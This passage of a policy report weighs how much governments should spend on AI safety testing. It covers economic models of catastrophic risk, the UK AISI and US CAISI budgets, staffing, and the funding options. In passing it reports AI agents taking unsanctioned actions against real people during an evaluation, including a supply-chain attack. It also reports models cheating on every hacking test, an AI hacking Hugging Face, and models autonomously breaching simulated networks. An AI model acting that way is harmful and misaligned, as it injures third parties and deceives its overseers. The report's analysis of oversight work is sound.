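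His full baseline is less cautious. He assumes a 1% risk, at most half of which could be removed by spending, and that spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

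| Assumption | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Disaster would come after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9 |
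| Disaster would come after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Includes one future generation | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, because a society that removes most of the risk cheaply has less reason to continue.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs, recommended spending was at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is about $290 billion a year, or 29,000 times CAISI's limit. In 33% of the runs, it was zero because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

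These percentages look much too high given the paper's own numbers. In the March 2025 draft, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so the cost would be about four times the benefit. The model seems to include ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption.

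If the calculation counts all ten years of cost, the first dollar would prevent only about 42 cents of expected harm at the baseline values, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The first dollar would break even at a starting risk of about 2.4% and prevent about $2 of harm at 5%, the lower of the two survey medians. It would also prevent about $1.25 at the original 1% risk if the calculation included Jones's one future generation. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones kept his conclusion about spending at least 1% of GDP, but the corrected figures support it only for people who expect a higher risk, have more confidence in the spending or care about future generations.

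The model is of little help in judging the value of a testing office because it assumes that safety spending works equally well wherever the money goes. The first $100 million could pay for unusually valuable tests or for reports that no developer acts on.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner use a different method and reach a conclusion similar to Jones's. They calculate that even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. They call underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" and note that current spending is close to zero as a share of the world economy. This remains true despite the recent growth in donations, since $1.85 billion is less than 0.002% of world output. But a small share shows underspending only if more money would reduce the risk.

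### Fixed shares and other regulators' budgets

Setting safety spending as a fixed share of research budgets avoids the need to estimate tiny probabilities. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third" of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

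A third of the $4.2 billion that federal agencies reported for AI research in FY2025 would be $1.4 billion. The widest plausible range for current federal spending on safety research is $20 million to $390 million. Raising it to $1.4 billion would pay for at least 670 more awards the size of AI Forge's, a new DARPA and NSF programme that gives university teams about $1.5 million each to study how to understand and control AI systems. Spending that much more would depend on finding enough qualified researchers.

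The one-third figure comes from a judgement that safety should receive funding "comparable" to AI capabilities, and the paper includes no calculation showing that a quarter or a half would be worse. Other proposals use different shares. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on keeping superintelligent AI under control. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes this pledge and a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of computing for safety research.

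Gan's model gives some support for setting aside a fixed share for safety. It divides an AI company's computing among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research, starting with 5% for safety. A constant share chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one chosen with that knowledge. This no longer holds if safety research also makes models more capable, which Gan notes legitimate safety research can do. The model's catastrophe risks of 25% and 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so a government can't use its results to decide what share to choose.

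A fixed share also encourages agencies to meet the target by relabelling their existing work on reliable AI as "safety". It also ties safety funding to the size of the research budget. The president's FY2026 request would have cut AI research from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion, which would have lowered a one-third target by about $460 million even though companies were still building more powerful models.

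Comparisons with other safety agencies are also imperfect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of about $1 billion a year, the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office a little under $2 billion, and the Food and Drug Administration about $7 billion, some of it from industry fees. Even the smallest of these is about 100 times CAISI's limit. Bengio and colleagues point to medicines and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk.

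But these agencies license products, inspect sites and can stop companies from operating. CAISI has none of these powers, and it tests a small number of models, while the Food and Drug Administration oversees thousands of products. The comparison is useful for estimating the cost of licensing AI systems. It doesn't show that voluntary testing deserves a similar budget, or that the other agencies' budgets are right.

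### The case against spending on catastrophes

Sceptics of catastrophic risk can accept most of this economics and still oppose a larger budget. Their best argument is that the important numbers are invented. Even a very unlikely disaster can justify almost any spending if it is imagined to be large enough, and the same method would support huge budgets for many other threats. Spending on known dangers has a better record. If a health programme saves a life for every $2 million, then $100 million saves 50 people, while the testing in the break-even example saves ten on average but would probably save nobody.

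Private spending strengthens this argument. The economic rule depends on what the next dollar would achieve, and donors planning to give $1.85 billion this year have presumably already funded many of the most promising projects. Sceptics can also point out that AI may save lives, so delaying it could mean more deaths. In slides on whether to develop AI at all, Jones (2025) shows that fairly cautious people would accept a risk of at most 2% in return for faster economic growth, but might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates.

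These objections are much stronger against spending 1% of GDP than against spending $10 million or $27 million. A small programme of voluntary tests is unlikely to delay a cure for cancer. It also gives the government information, so Congress doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to tell it. If repeated tests show that models give people little help with weapons or hacking, Congress has a reason to cut the budget. Still, a sceptic can fairly ask CAISI to show that its results change what developers or officials do.

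### The case from ordinary harms and trade

Some safety spending makes sense even if catastrophic risk is zero. AI systems give bad advice, misread medical images and expose private data often enough for the failures to be counted. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that these failures cost the country $1 billion a year. NIST's $55 million AI budget would pay for itself if better tests and standards prevented 5.5% of the damage. Researchers could check whether they do by comparing organisations that use the standards with similar ones that don't, which is impossible for a disaster that has never happened.

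Companies already have reasons to prevent many of these failures, as Tsoy's travel agencies do. The public-goods argument still applies to testing methods, because a hospital can choose a safer diagnostic system only if it can compare the systems on offer. Without a common test, a developer that spends more on accuracy has trouble proving to customers that its system is more accurate, and a careless rival can advertise the same quality.

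Common standards can also make trade cheaper. If two countries accept the same test, a developer can pay for it once and sell in both. If 100 companies each saved $500,000 a year on duplicate testing, they would save $50 million in total, close to NIST's whole AI budget. Smaller companies would probably gain most, since large ones can spread the cost of a second test over more customers. The saving depends on other governments accepting the American method, which NIST can't guarantee.

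Companies that expect to save money this way have a reason to pay for standards themselves, which weakens the case for using taxes. Public money is more clearly useful for keeping the largest companies from writing tests that suit their own products, and for including hospitals, small businesses and others that can't afford to send staff to standards meetings. This argument mostly supports the roughly $45 million of NIST's AI work outside CAISI. It also supports CAISI's tests of hacking ability, because ordinary cybercrime already does a lot of damage, but it gives little reason to test whether a model could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

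## Could a government testing body make good use of a much larger budget?

Britain's experience suggests that a government testing body could make good use of a much larger budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown from about 30 technical staff in 2024 to more than 100, and AI companies' own safety documents list flaws that it found. But CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that extra money might achieve little without other changes. It lost two directors in about three months, and the administration told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

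### What testing costs

Most AISI job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026. AISI also pays a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary. An employee in the middle of the scale, on £110,000, therefore costs about £128,000 a year before payroll taxes. A hundred of them would cost £12.8 million, about a fifth of AISI's £60 million yearly budget. Even at the top salary, they would cost £16.7 million. The rest of the budget has to cover other staff, computing, contractors, security and grants.

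Running a test can be cheap. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The figures in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
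|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 out of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total. Building the test cost far more, because AISI and its contractor spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If five people on £128,000 a year had worked on it full time (an illustrative guess), their time would have cost about $360,000, roughly 50 times as much as the runs.

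Computing costs rise when evaluators give a model longer to work. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable a model appears and how hard a task it can solve. A test that saves money by limiting computing can therefore fail to show that a model is dangerous.

Contractors supply skills that a testing body may not need all year. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and two other firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped write AISI's advanced hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. SpecterOps also hosts ready-made simulated networks for AI testing, which it advertises in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A testing body with a sudden budget increase could buy some of this work before hiring many people. NIST's plan for CAISI already includes $3 million for research contracts.

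Security is harder to price, but it has already failed once at AISI. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI has since tightened its security and said in October that work remained. A body that ran ten times as many tests with the same defences would have many more chances to repeat the accident, so part of any budget increase would have to pay for containment.

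### What AISI has produced

AISI had taken on 23 researchers by February 2024, and its technical team passed 30 that May. It now has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Between February and late October 2026, AISI published about 40 blog posts. Some only announce partnerships, but most report research or release tools. One study found that the best freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Another found that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological AI models made them safer, but that further training could undo the protection. AISI has also given away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, since April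 2024, so laboratories that have never worked with AISI can benefit from its budget.

AISI's most striking result so far came from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and lacked the deliberate weakness that AISI had put in earlier networks for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two models still broke in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own hacking tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

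AISI tested these models with their safeguards against hacking switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that any member of the public could use them to break into a well-run company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test detected a real difference between older and newer models.

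### Did the results change anyone's decisions?

AISI influences companies most clearly by finding flaws for them to fix. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. A list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or whether the fixes lasted. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that AISI helps companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use, but this is the government's account of its own institute.

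Zero Energy seems to have confirmed OpenAI's decision rather than changed it. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability when it launched the model in November. AISI tested the model shortly before the launch, so OpenAI may have considered the results, but it released the model anyway.

The effect on government advice is easier to see. The NCSC, which had reviewed Zero Energy's design, responded on the day the results came out with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reassess their defences. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the agency had also issued international warnings after AISI measured large gains in hacking ability in April.

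AISI has also fixed several real problems in its own systems as a direct result of its research. In a two-week exercise, its staff used AI models to search a test version of its research platform for configuration mistakes. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps protect other public bodies, published a similar study.

None of these examples shows a company delaying or abandoning a model because of AISI. They support funding a body of AISI's size but are weak evidence for funding one several times larger. AISI could make a better case for a larger budget by publishing, once it is safe, what each developer changed after a test and whether the fix held up when tested again.

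### CAISI's year without a permanent leader

CAISI has less money than AISI, though slightly more than its appropriation. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. By the same account, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee.

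Some of CAISI's problems in 2026 had little to do with its budget. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he lasted four days. The department told the Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The administration had earlier declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its technology.

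His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was also running the centre.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were worried about models helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and CAISI was expected to continue its tests in private.

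Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But AISI published its Zero Energy results with the NCSC's involvement, so a government can warn the public without disclosing everything. The pause also weakens the argument that testing is a public good. If CAISI can't publish the eight reports NIST has promised for 2027, the extra money will mostly pay for findings that only officials see.

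Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

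Republicans have objected too. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because its reports on flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) also describes the order's new system for testing hacking ability in secret. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it. The NSA's director decides when to share results with researchers and developers, and developers can't use the results to fix their models until they receive them.

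Some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. The administration has cut the staff of one of those agencies, CISA, by a third and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but didn't release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Congress would find it hard to judge whether a larger CAISI budget would fill a gap or duplicate secret work.

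### Would being closer to the President help?

Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The AP story, carried by ABC News, describes a worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that closeness to President Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

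AISI has benefited from being close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office when it recruits. But unlike CAISI, it has kept publishing unwelcome results, including an account of its own security failure. A testing body can work closely with the head of government and stay credible if outsiders can still see its findings.

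The financial benefit is also uncertain. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI before the reports of the new arrangement, so CAISI didn't need the arrangement to win the President's support for an increase. Appropriators may be less willing to fund an office that won't answer their questions about missing reports.

CAISI's influence inside the government has been weak. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's model went offline. CAISI appears to have tested it a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the President's senior advisers. A regular place in the advisers' discussions might help CAISI more than a larger budget, provided it remained free to report results they disliked.

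### Can a government hire the right people?

AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than governments do, often partly in shares. AISI narrows the gap by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. In the middle of its scale, the base salary is £61,620 and the allowance adds between £43,380 and £53,380. AISI's top salary is £145,000 (about $194,000), which is 15% more than the $169,279 that NIST plans to offer for the better-paid technical posts at CAISI.

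Lower pay hasn't stopped either body from recruiting respected specialists. Between them, AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A government can offer researchers early access to several companies' models, which no single company can, and freedom from pressure to launch products. These benefits have been enough to recruit a team of about 100, but they may not be enough for one of 500, because the researchers most willing to accept lower pay probably applied first.

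Money doesn't solve every staffing problem. Rigid promotion rules frustrate British staff, and slow security checks can exclude experts from secret discussions if they haven't lived in the country for long, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. AISI normally expects applicants for the programme manager's job to have lived in Britain for the past five years. In the United States, Burns's removal may put people off more than the salary does. Many of the best-qualified candidates have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and they now have reason to wonder whether they could lose the job because of a former employer.

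### Are the tests good enough to expand?

The science of measuring AI is still immature. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model has the skill being tested.

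Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first set of attempts. If the next model succeeds every time too, AISI won't be able to tell from Zero Energy alone how much stronger it is. A critic could fairly object to paying for many more tests that may be out of date within months.

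Weaknesses in current testing methods are a better argument against buying large numbers of today's tests than against a larger budget. AISI discovered most of these weaknesses through its own research, and fixing them takes people and computing. It has released one tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test, and another that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. A government worried about weak methods could spend most of a budget increase on this kind of work and on replacing tests that are no longer useful.

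A related objection is that public money could lock in testing standards too early. If an official standard had set a low computing limit for every hacking test, developers would have used it and their results would have looked comparable, but AISI's later research showed that such limits can hide what a model can do. Companies might also train their models to pass the official test without making them safer in other ways.

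Governments can reduce this danger by standardising what evaluators report before they standardise what counts as a pass. A report on a hacking test could state how many attempts the model had, how much computing power it used, whether its safeguards were on and whether anyone defended the network. Readers could then compare tests even as the methods changed. In July 2026 an international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul to continue work on best practice, and it kept a list of open questions alongside the points of agreement. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies will choose their own methods in the meantime.

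### Testing only what companies allow

*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation. These agreements are voluntary, as is the executive order's new arrangement, which lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. A company that disliked a result could refuse to cooperate next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

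So far, companies have mostly chosen to cooperate. They get free help in finding flaws, and customers trust a good result from a government more than a company's own claims. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it regularly tests models before release. Neither body needs permission to test models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

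A larger budget can also help evaluators make better use of the access they get. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of median length would have taken nearly eight days if done one after another, so AISI must have done several at once. A body with too few staff or too little computing would have had to do fewer runs. But a larger budget can't make a reluctant company hand over a model, because only a law could do that.

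### How quickly should the budget grow?

Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, acknowledged in June 2026 that nobody yet knew the right budget, Roll Call reported. His bill calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more money and powers and whether it should leave NIST.

This uncertainty is a reason to increase the budget in stages. NIST left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in FY2025, so it might not be able to spend a sudden tenfold increase well. The requested $27 million is a more manageable first step, because most of it would go to new posts, contracts and equipment that NIST has already planned. Before adding much more, Congress could check how many of the posts CAISI had filled, how many reports it had been free to publish and what developers had fixed because of its tests. Appointing a permanent director and lifting the limits on publication would cost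 almost nothing, and the administration could do both before Congress agrees on a budget.

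## Should more safety money come out of chip spending or from elsewhere?

Cutting chip subsidies would not by itself give CAISI any money, because agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress set for it. A $100 million annual budget for CAISI would equal about 0.2% of the $52.7 billion in CHIPS money. CAISI competes more directly for funding with the other agencies in the annual bill that funds NIST. The Senate's FY2027 draft of that bill totals $81.1 billion, of which $100 million is a little over 0.1%.

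### Do the two budgets compete?

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded all but about $3.8 billion of the factory money. Roughly half of the $11 billion research fund still has no announced recipient. These remaining sums are large compared with CAISI's needs, since an amount equal to SandboxAQ's $500 million award would fund CAISI for five years at $100 million a year.

There is a legal obstacle to using chip money for AI safety testing. OpenOMB's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS)*, a record of the White House budget office's spending approvals, shows $44 million moving from the chip fund to NIST's main research account, which also pays for CAISI. But transferred money normally keeps its original purpose, so NIST can't use it to test AI models.

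Congress could change what the chip money is for. It did something similar in 2024 when it moved $3.5 billion to Secure Enclave, although that programme also pays for chips. It could also cancel some of the unspent chip money and give CAISI an appropriation in the same law. But lawmakers put the chip money outside the yearly spending ceiling, so cancelling it wouldn't automatically make room for CAISI under that ceiling. The chip money will also run out, and CAISI needs money for salaries every year.

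Chip and safety funding could soon compete directly. The last instalment of factory money arrived in FY2026, and the Congressional Research Service lists further support as something Congress may consider. If Congress provided another $5 billion for chips in each yearly bill, they would take about 6% of the Senate's total and compete with everything else in it.

For now, CAISI competes for funding with space exploration, policing and science. The table uses budget figures from the Senate Appropriations Committee to show where the $90 million needed to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million could come from.

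| Who gives up $90 million | Budget in the Senate draft | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Every agency in the bill, in proportion | $81.1bn | 0.1% |
| FBI | $11.5bn | 0.8% |
| NSF | $8.8bn | 1% |
| NASA's Artemis Moon programme | $8.3bn | 1.1% |
| The rest of NIST | $1.1bn | 8% |
| Economic development assistance | $357.8m | 25% |

Few agencies would notice the cut if all of them shared it, but it would hurt NIST to find the money alone. The administration's FY2027 request already pairs an increase for CAISI with cuts to NIST's other laboratories. The size of the overall spending ceiling matters more than any of these trades, because the Senate's total is $3.7 billion higher than the House's, and 2.4% of that difference would cover the $90 million.

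Nobody has settled on $100 million as the right sum. FedScoop reported that Jay Obernolte was still pressing for more money in July, when he told a hearing that an OpenAI model's hacking of Hugging Face showed the urgency of CAISI's work. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI's funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI plan.

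The highest estimate comes from a memo for the Federation of American Scientists on an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises its costs as $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. At the top of both ranges, the first year could cost $430 million, more than the Senate draft provides for the whole export-control bureau. A sum that large would force appropriators to make a visible cut elsewhere. All of these figures come from people who want a bigger centre, so they are better evidence of what supporters want than of what CAISI could usefully spend.

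### Does chip support itself make AI safer?

If chip subsidies already make AI safer, there is less reason to see the two budgets as opposed. Supporters of this view can point to the 2022 law, which required the Commerce Department to prioritize a secure supply of chips for national security and critical infrastructure. A country that doesn't fear losing its chip supply may feel less pressure to rush AI development. Making advanced processors at home might also give the government more say over who gets them. Chips can also include safeguards, such as a feature that reports a processor's location, which would help investigators find smuggled ones.

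The opposing argument is that subsidies make computing cheaper and more plentiful, and developers use the extra computing to build more capable systems before anyone knows how to test or control them. On this view, chip spending adds to CAISI's work, so moving money from chips to safety would both limit that work and help pay for it.

Both arguments depend on how far American subsidies change the supply of AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors, and most of its leading-edge factories are in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell processors from TSMC's subsidised factory in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore have stopped the supply of finished processors even with the Arizona factory running. Amkor and SK hynix have awards for packaging plants in the United States that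 could help reduce this dependence. But GAO warns that the government has no plan for packaging research, which could leave the country reliant on others.

US leverage over chip buyers depends even less on the subsidies. American companies lead in chip design and chipmaking equipment, so US export rules can apply to a processor made in Taiwan. In the smuggling case that the export bureau described to Congress, the servers were diverted after they were sold, when it no longer mattered where the chips were made. An American factory helps protect the supply of chips, but export agents do more to control where they end up.

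Hardware safeguards are a stronger reason to fund chip research than chip factories, because companies such as Nvidia decide what features go into a processor and the factory makes chips to the design it receives. The law that set up the chip research programme lists "metrology for security and supply chain verification", or ways to measure whether a chip is genuine and secure, among its technical areas. The department accepts proposals in that area, but none of its first three company awards under the new approach was mainly for security.

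The speed argument is harder to judge. The most advanced chips can cost up to 40% more to make in the United States than in Asia, so much of the subsidy only offsets that difference. If TSMC would otherwise have built the same factory in Taiwan, the subsidy doesn't increase the world's supply of AI chips. But the median grant covers about 14% of a project's capital cost, and the tax credit can now cover another 35%. Together, they could persuade companies to build more factories in total, or to build them sooner. Most of that extra capacity would arrive late in the decade, since several of the largest factories won't open until then.

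A factory that protects the chip supply also increases it, so the benefit comes with some risk. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on how carefully American developers use the computing, which chip policy doesn't affect. A secure supply gives developers more time for testing only if someone funds the tests.

### Where else could the money come from?

The main alternatives differ in who pays and in who gains influence over the testers.

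| Source | Who pays | Law needed | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger appropriation | Taxpayers | The yearly spending bill | Pressure from the White House or Congress |
| Fixed share of AI or chip research money | Taxpayers, through fewer research grants | A statute or a condition in a spending bill | Agencies that promote AI decide what counts as safety |
| Government shareholdings | Taxpayers, who give up the proceeds | A law that lets NIST keep the money | The budget follows a company's share price |
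| Fees on developers | AI companies | A law that imposes the fee | Companies bargain over the agency's goals |
| Mandatory paid audits | AI companies | A federal or state law that requires audits | Companies choose and pay their auditors |
| Public computing for safety researchers | Taxpayers | An appropriation, or new rules for existing computers | Officials choose who gets time |

A larger appropriation is the simplest option and would keep CAISI financially independent of the companies it tests. But the centre would remain vulnerable to interference from the officials who stopped its public reports in 2026. Congress could reduce that risk by making publication a condition of the funding. IFP suggests adding private donations through the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation for NIST that could help with recruitment. A foundation could act faster than an agency that waits for Congress,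 but gifts from AI companies or their investors would make CAISI dependent on the industry it tests.

In 1993 Congress required the federal human genome programme to spend at least 5% of its money on the ethical and legal issues the research raised. A similar rule for AI safety could set a smaller share, since $100 million is 2.4% of the $4.2 billion that agencies reported for AI research in FY2025. The same sum would be about 4.5% of an average year's chip research money.

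Using a share of the chip research fund is the closest thing to paying for safety out of chip spending, but Congress would have to amend the law first. The department's call for proposals already lists AI and "standards development" among its interests, according to GAO, but tests of AI models would be even harder to fit into the research programmes in the law than the department's recent awards. The fund also receives no new money after FY2026, so the share would eventually run out.

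NIST would need an exemption from Congress to keep any money from the government's Intel shares, because money that federal agencies receive normally goes to the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) includes such an exemption for the government's trade-promotion agency. It would let the agency keep $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302 of title 31", the law that contains the rule.

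A one-off sale of Intel shares could then pay for testing indefinitely if the proceeds went into an endowment. At a 4% annual return, $2.5 billion would produce $100 million a year. The $2.5 billion was about a tenth of the Intel stake's value in early November 2026, or 4% of its value in June. An endowment would free CAISI from stopgap laws, but Congress would lose a yearly chance to judge whether the centre was any good. Keeping the shares and spending the gains as they came would be worse, because CAISI would benefit when a company that sells chips to AI developers did well.

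Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, which protects individual decisions from the influence of the fees. The negotiations are more open to influence, since the industry can press for faster reviews in return for its money.

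Ten AI developers could cover $100 million by paying $10 million each. But drug companies pay fees because they can't sell a new drug without approval, while CAISI's tests are voluntary. A fee for voluntary tests would give developers a reason to drop out, so the tests would also have to be compulsory for the fee to work. A small tax on AI chips, an idea Charles Jones has raised, avoids this problem because buyers would pay it whether or not they cooperated with CAISI. On a hypothetical $100 billion of chip sales, a 0.1% tax would raise $100 million. The tax would also offset a little of the chip subsidies, which may appeal to people who worry that cheap computing speeds up AI.

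### Paying auditors without letting companies choose them

Paid audits need the least public money, and parts of the system already exist. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or how they should handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

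Serious investigations are also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. The computing for that one inquiry equals 4% of CAISI's yearly limit. A small non-profit would struggle to pay that much without help from the company under investigation.

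Public computing could remove some of this dependence. The $30 million that Congress gave the national AI research computing pilot in FY2026 would cover 75 such inquiries at $400,000 each. But researchers can use public computers to run only the models they can download. To study a closed model like OpenAI's, they still need the company's permission and usually its servers. Public computing is therefore more useful for developing test methods than for investigating the leading companies.

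AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks for independent evaluators, meaning ones that AI companies don't own or govern and that do no other significant business with them. It also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements. These terms would allow a company to pay for an audit, provided the payment didn't depend on the findings.

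Financial independence won't convince everyone that an evaluator is impartial. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked over their ties to the effective altruism movement. An evaluator that refuses company money and relies on donations can still look partisan, and a government centre can look like an arm of the administration.

Pooling the money would at least stop a company from rewarding or punishing its own auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, with written rules on who qualifies as an assessor. An outside manager also reduces the antitrust problem of competitors paying for something together. The AI Safety Fund, an existing pool for safety research, started with this structure.

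### The clearinghouse proposal

Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would put a federal body in charge of the pool. It has four parts:

- a clearinghouse through which the government directly oversees AI auditing firms;
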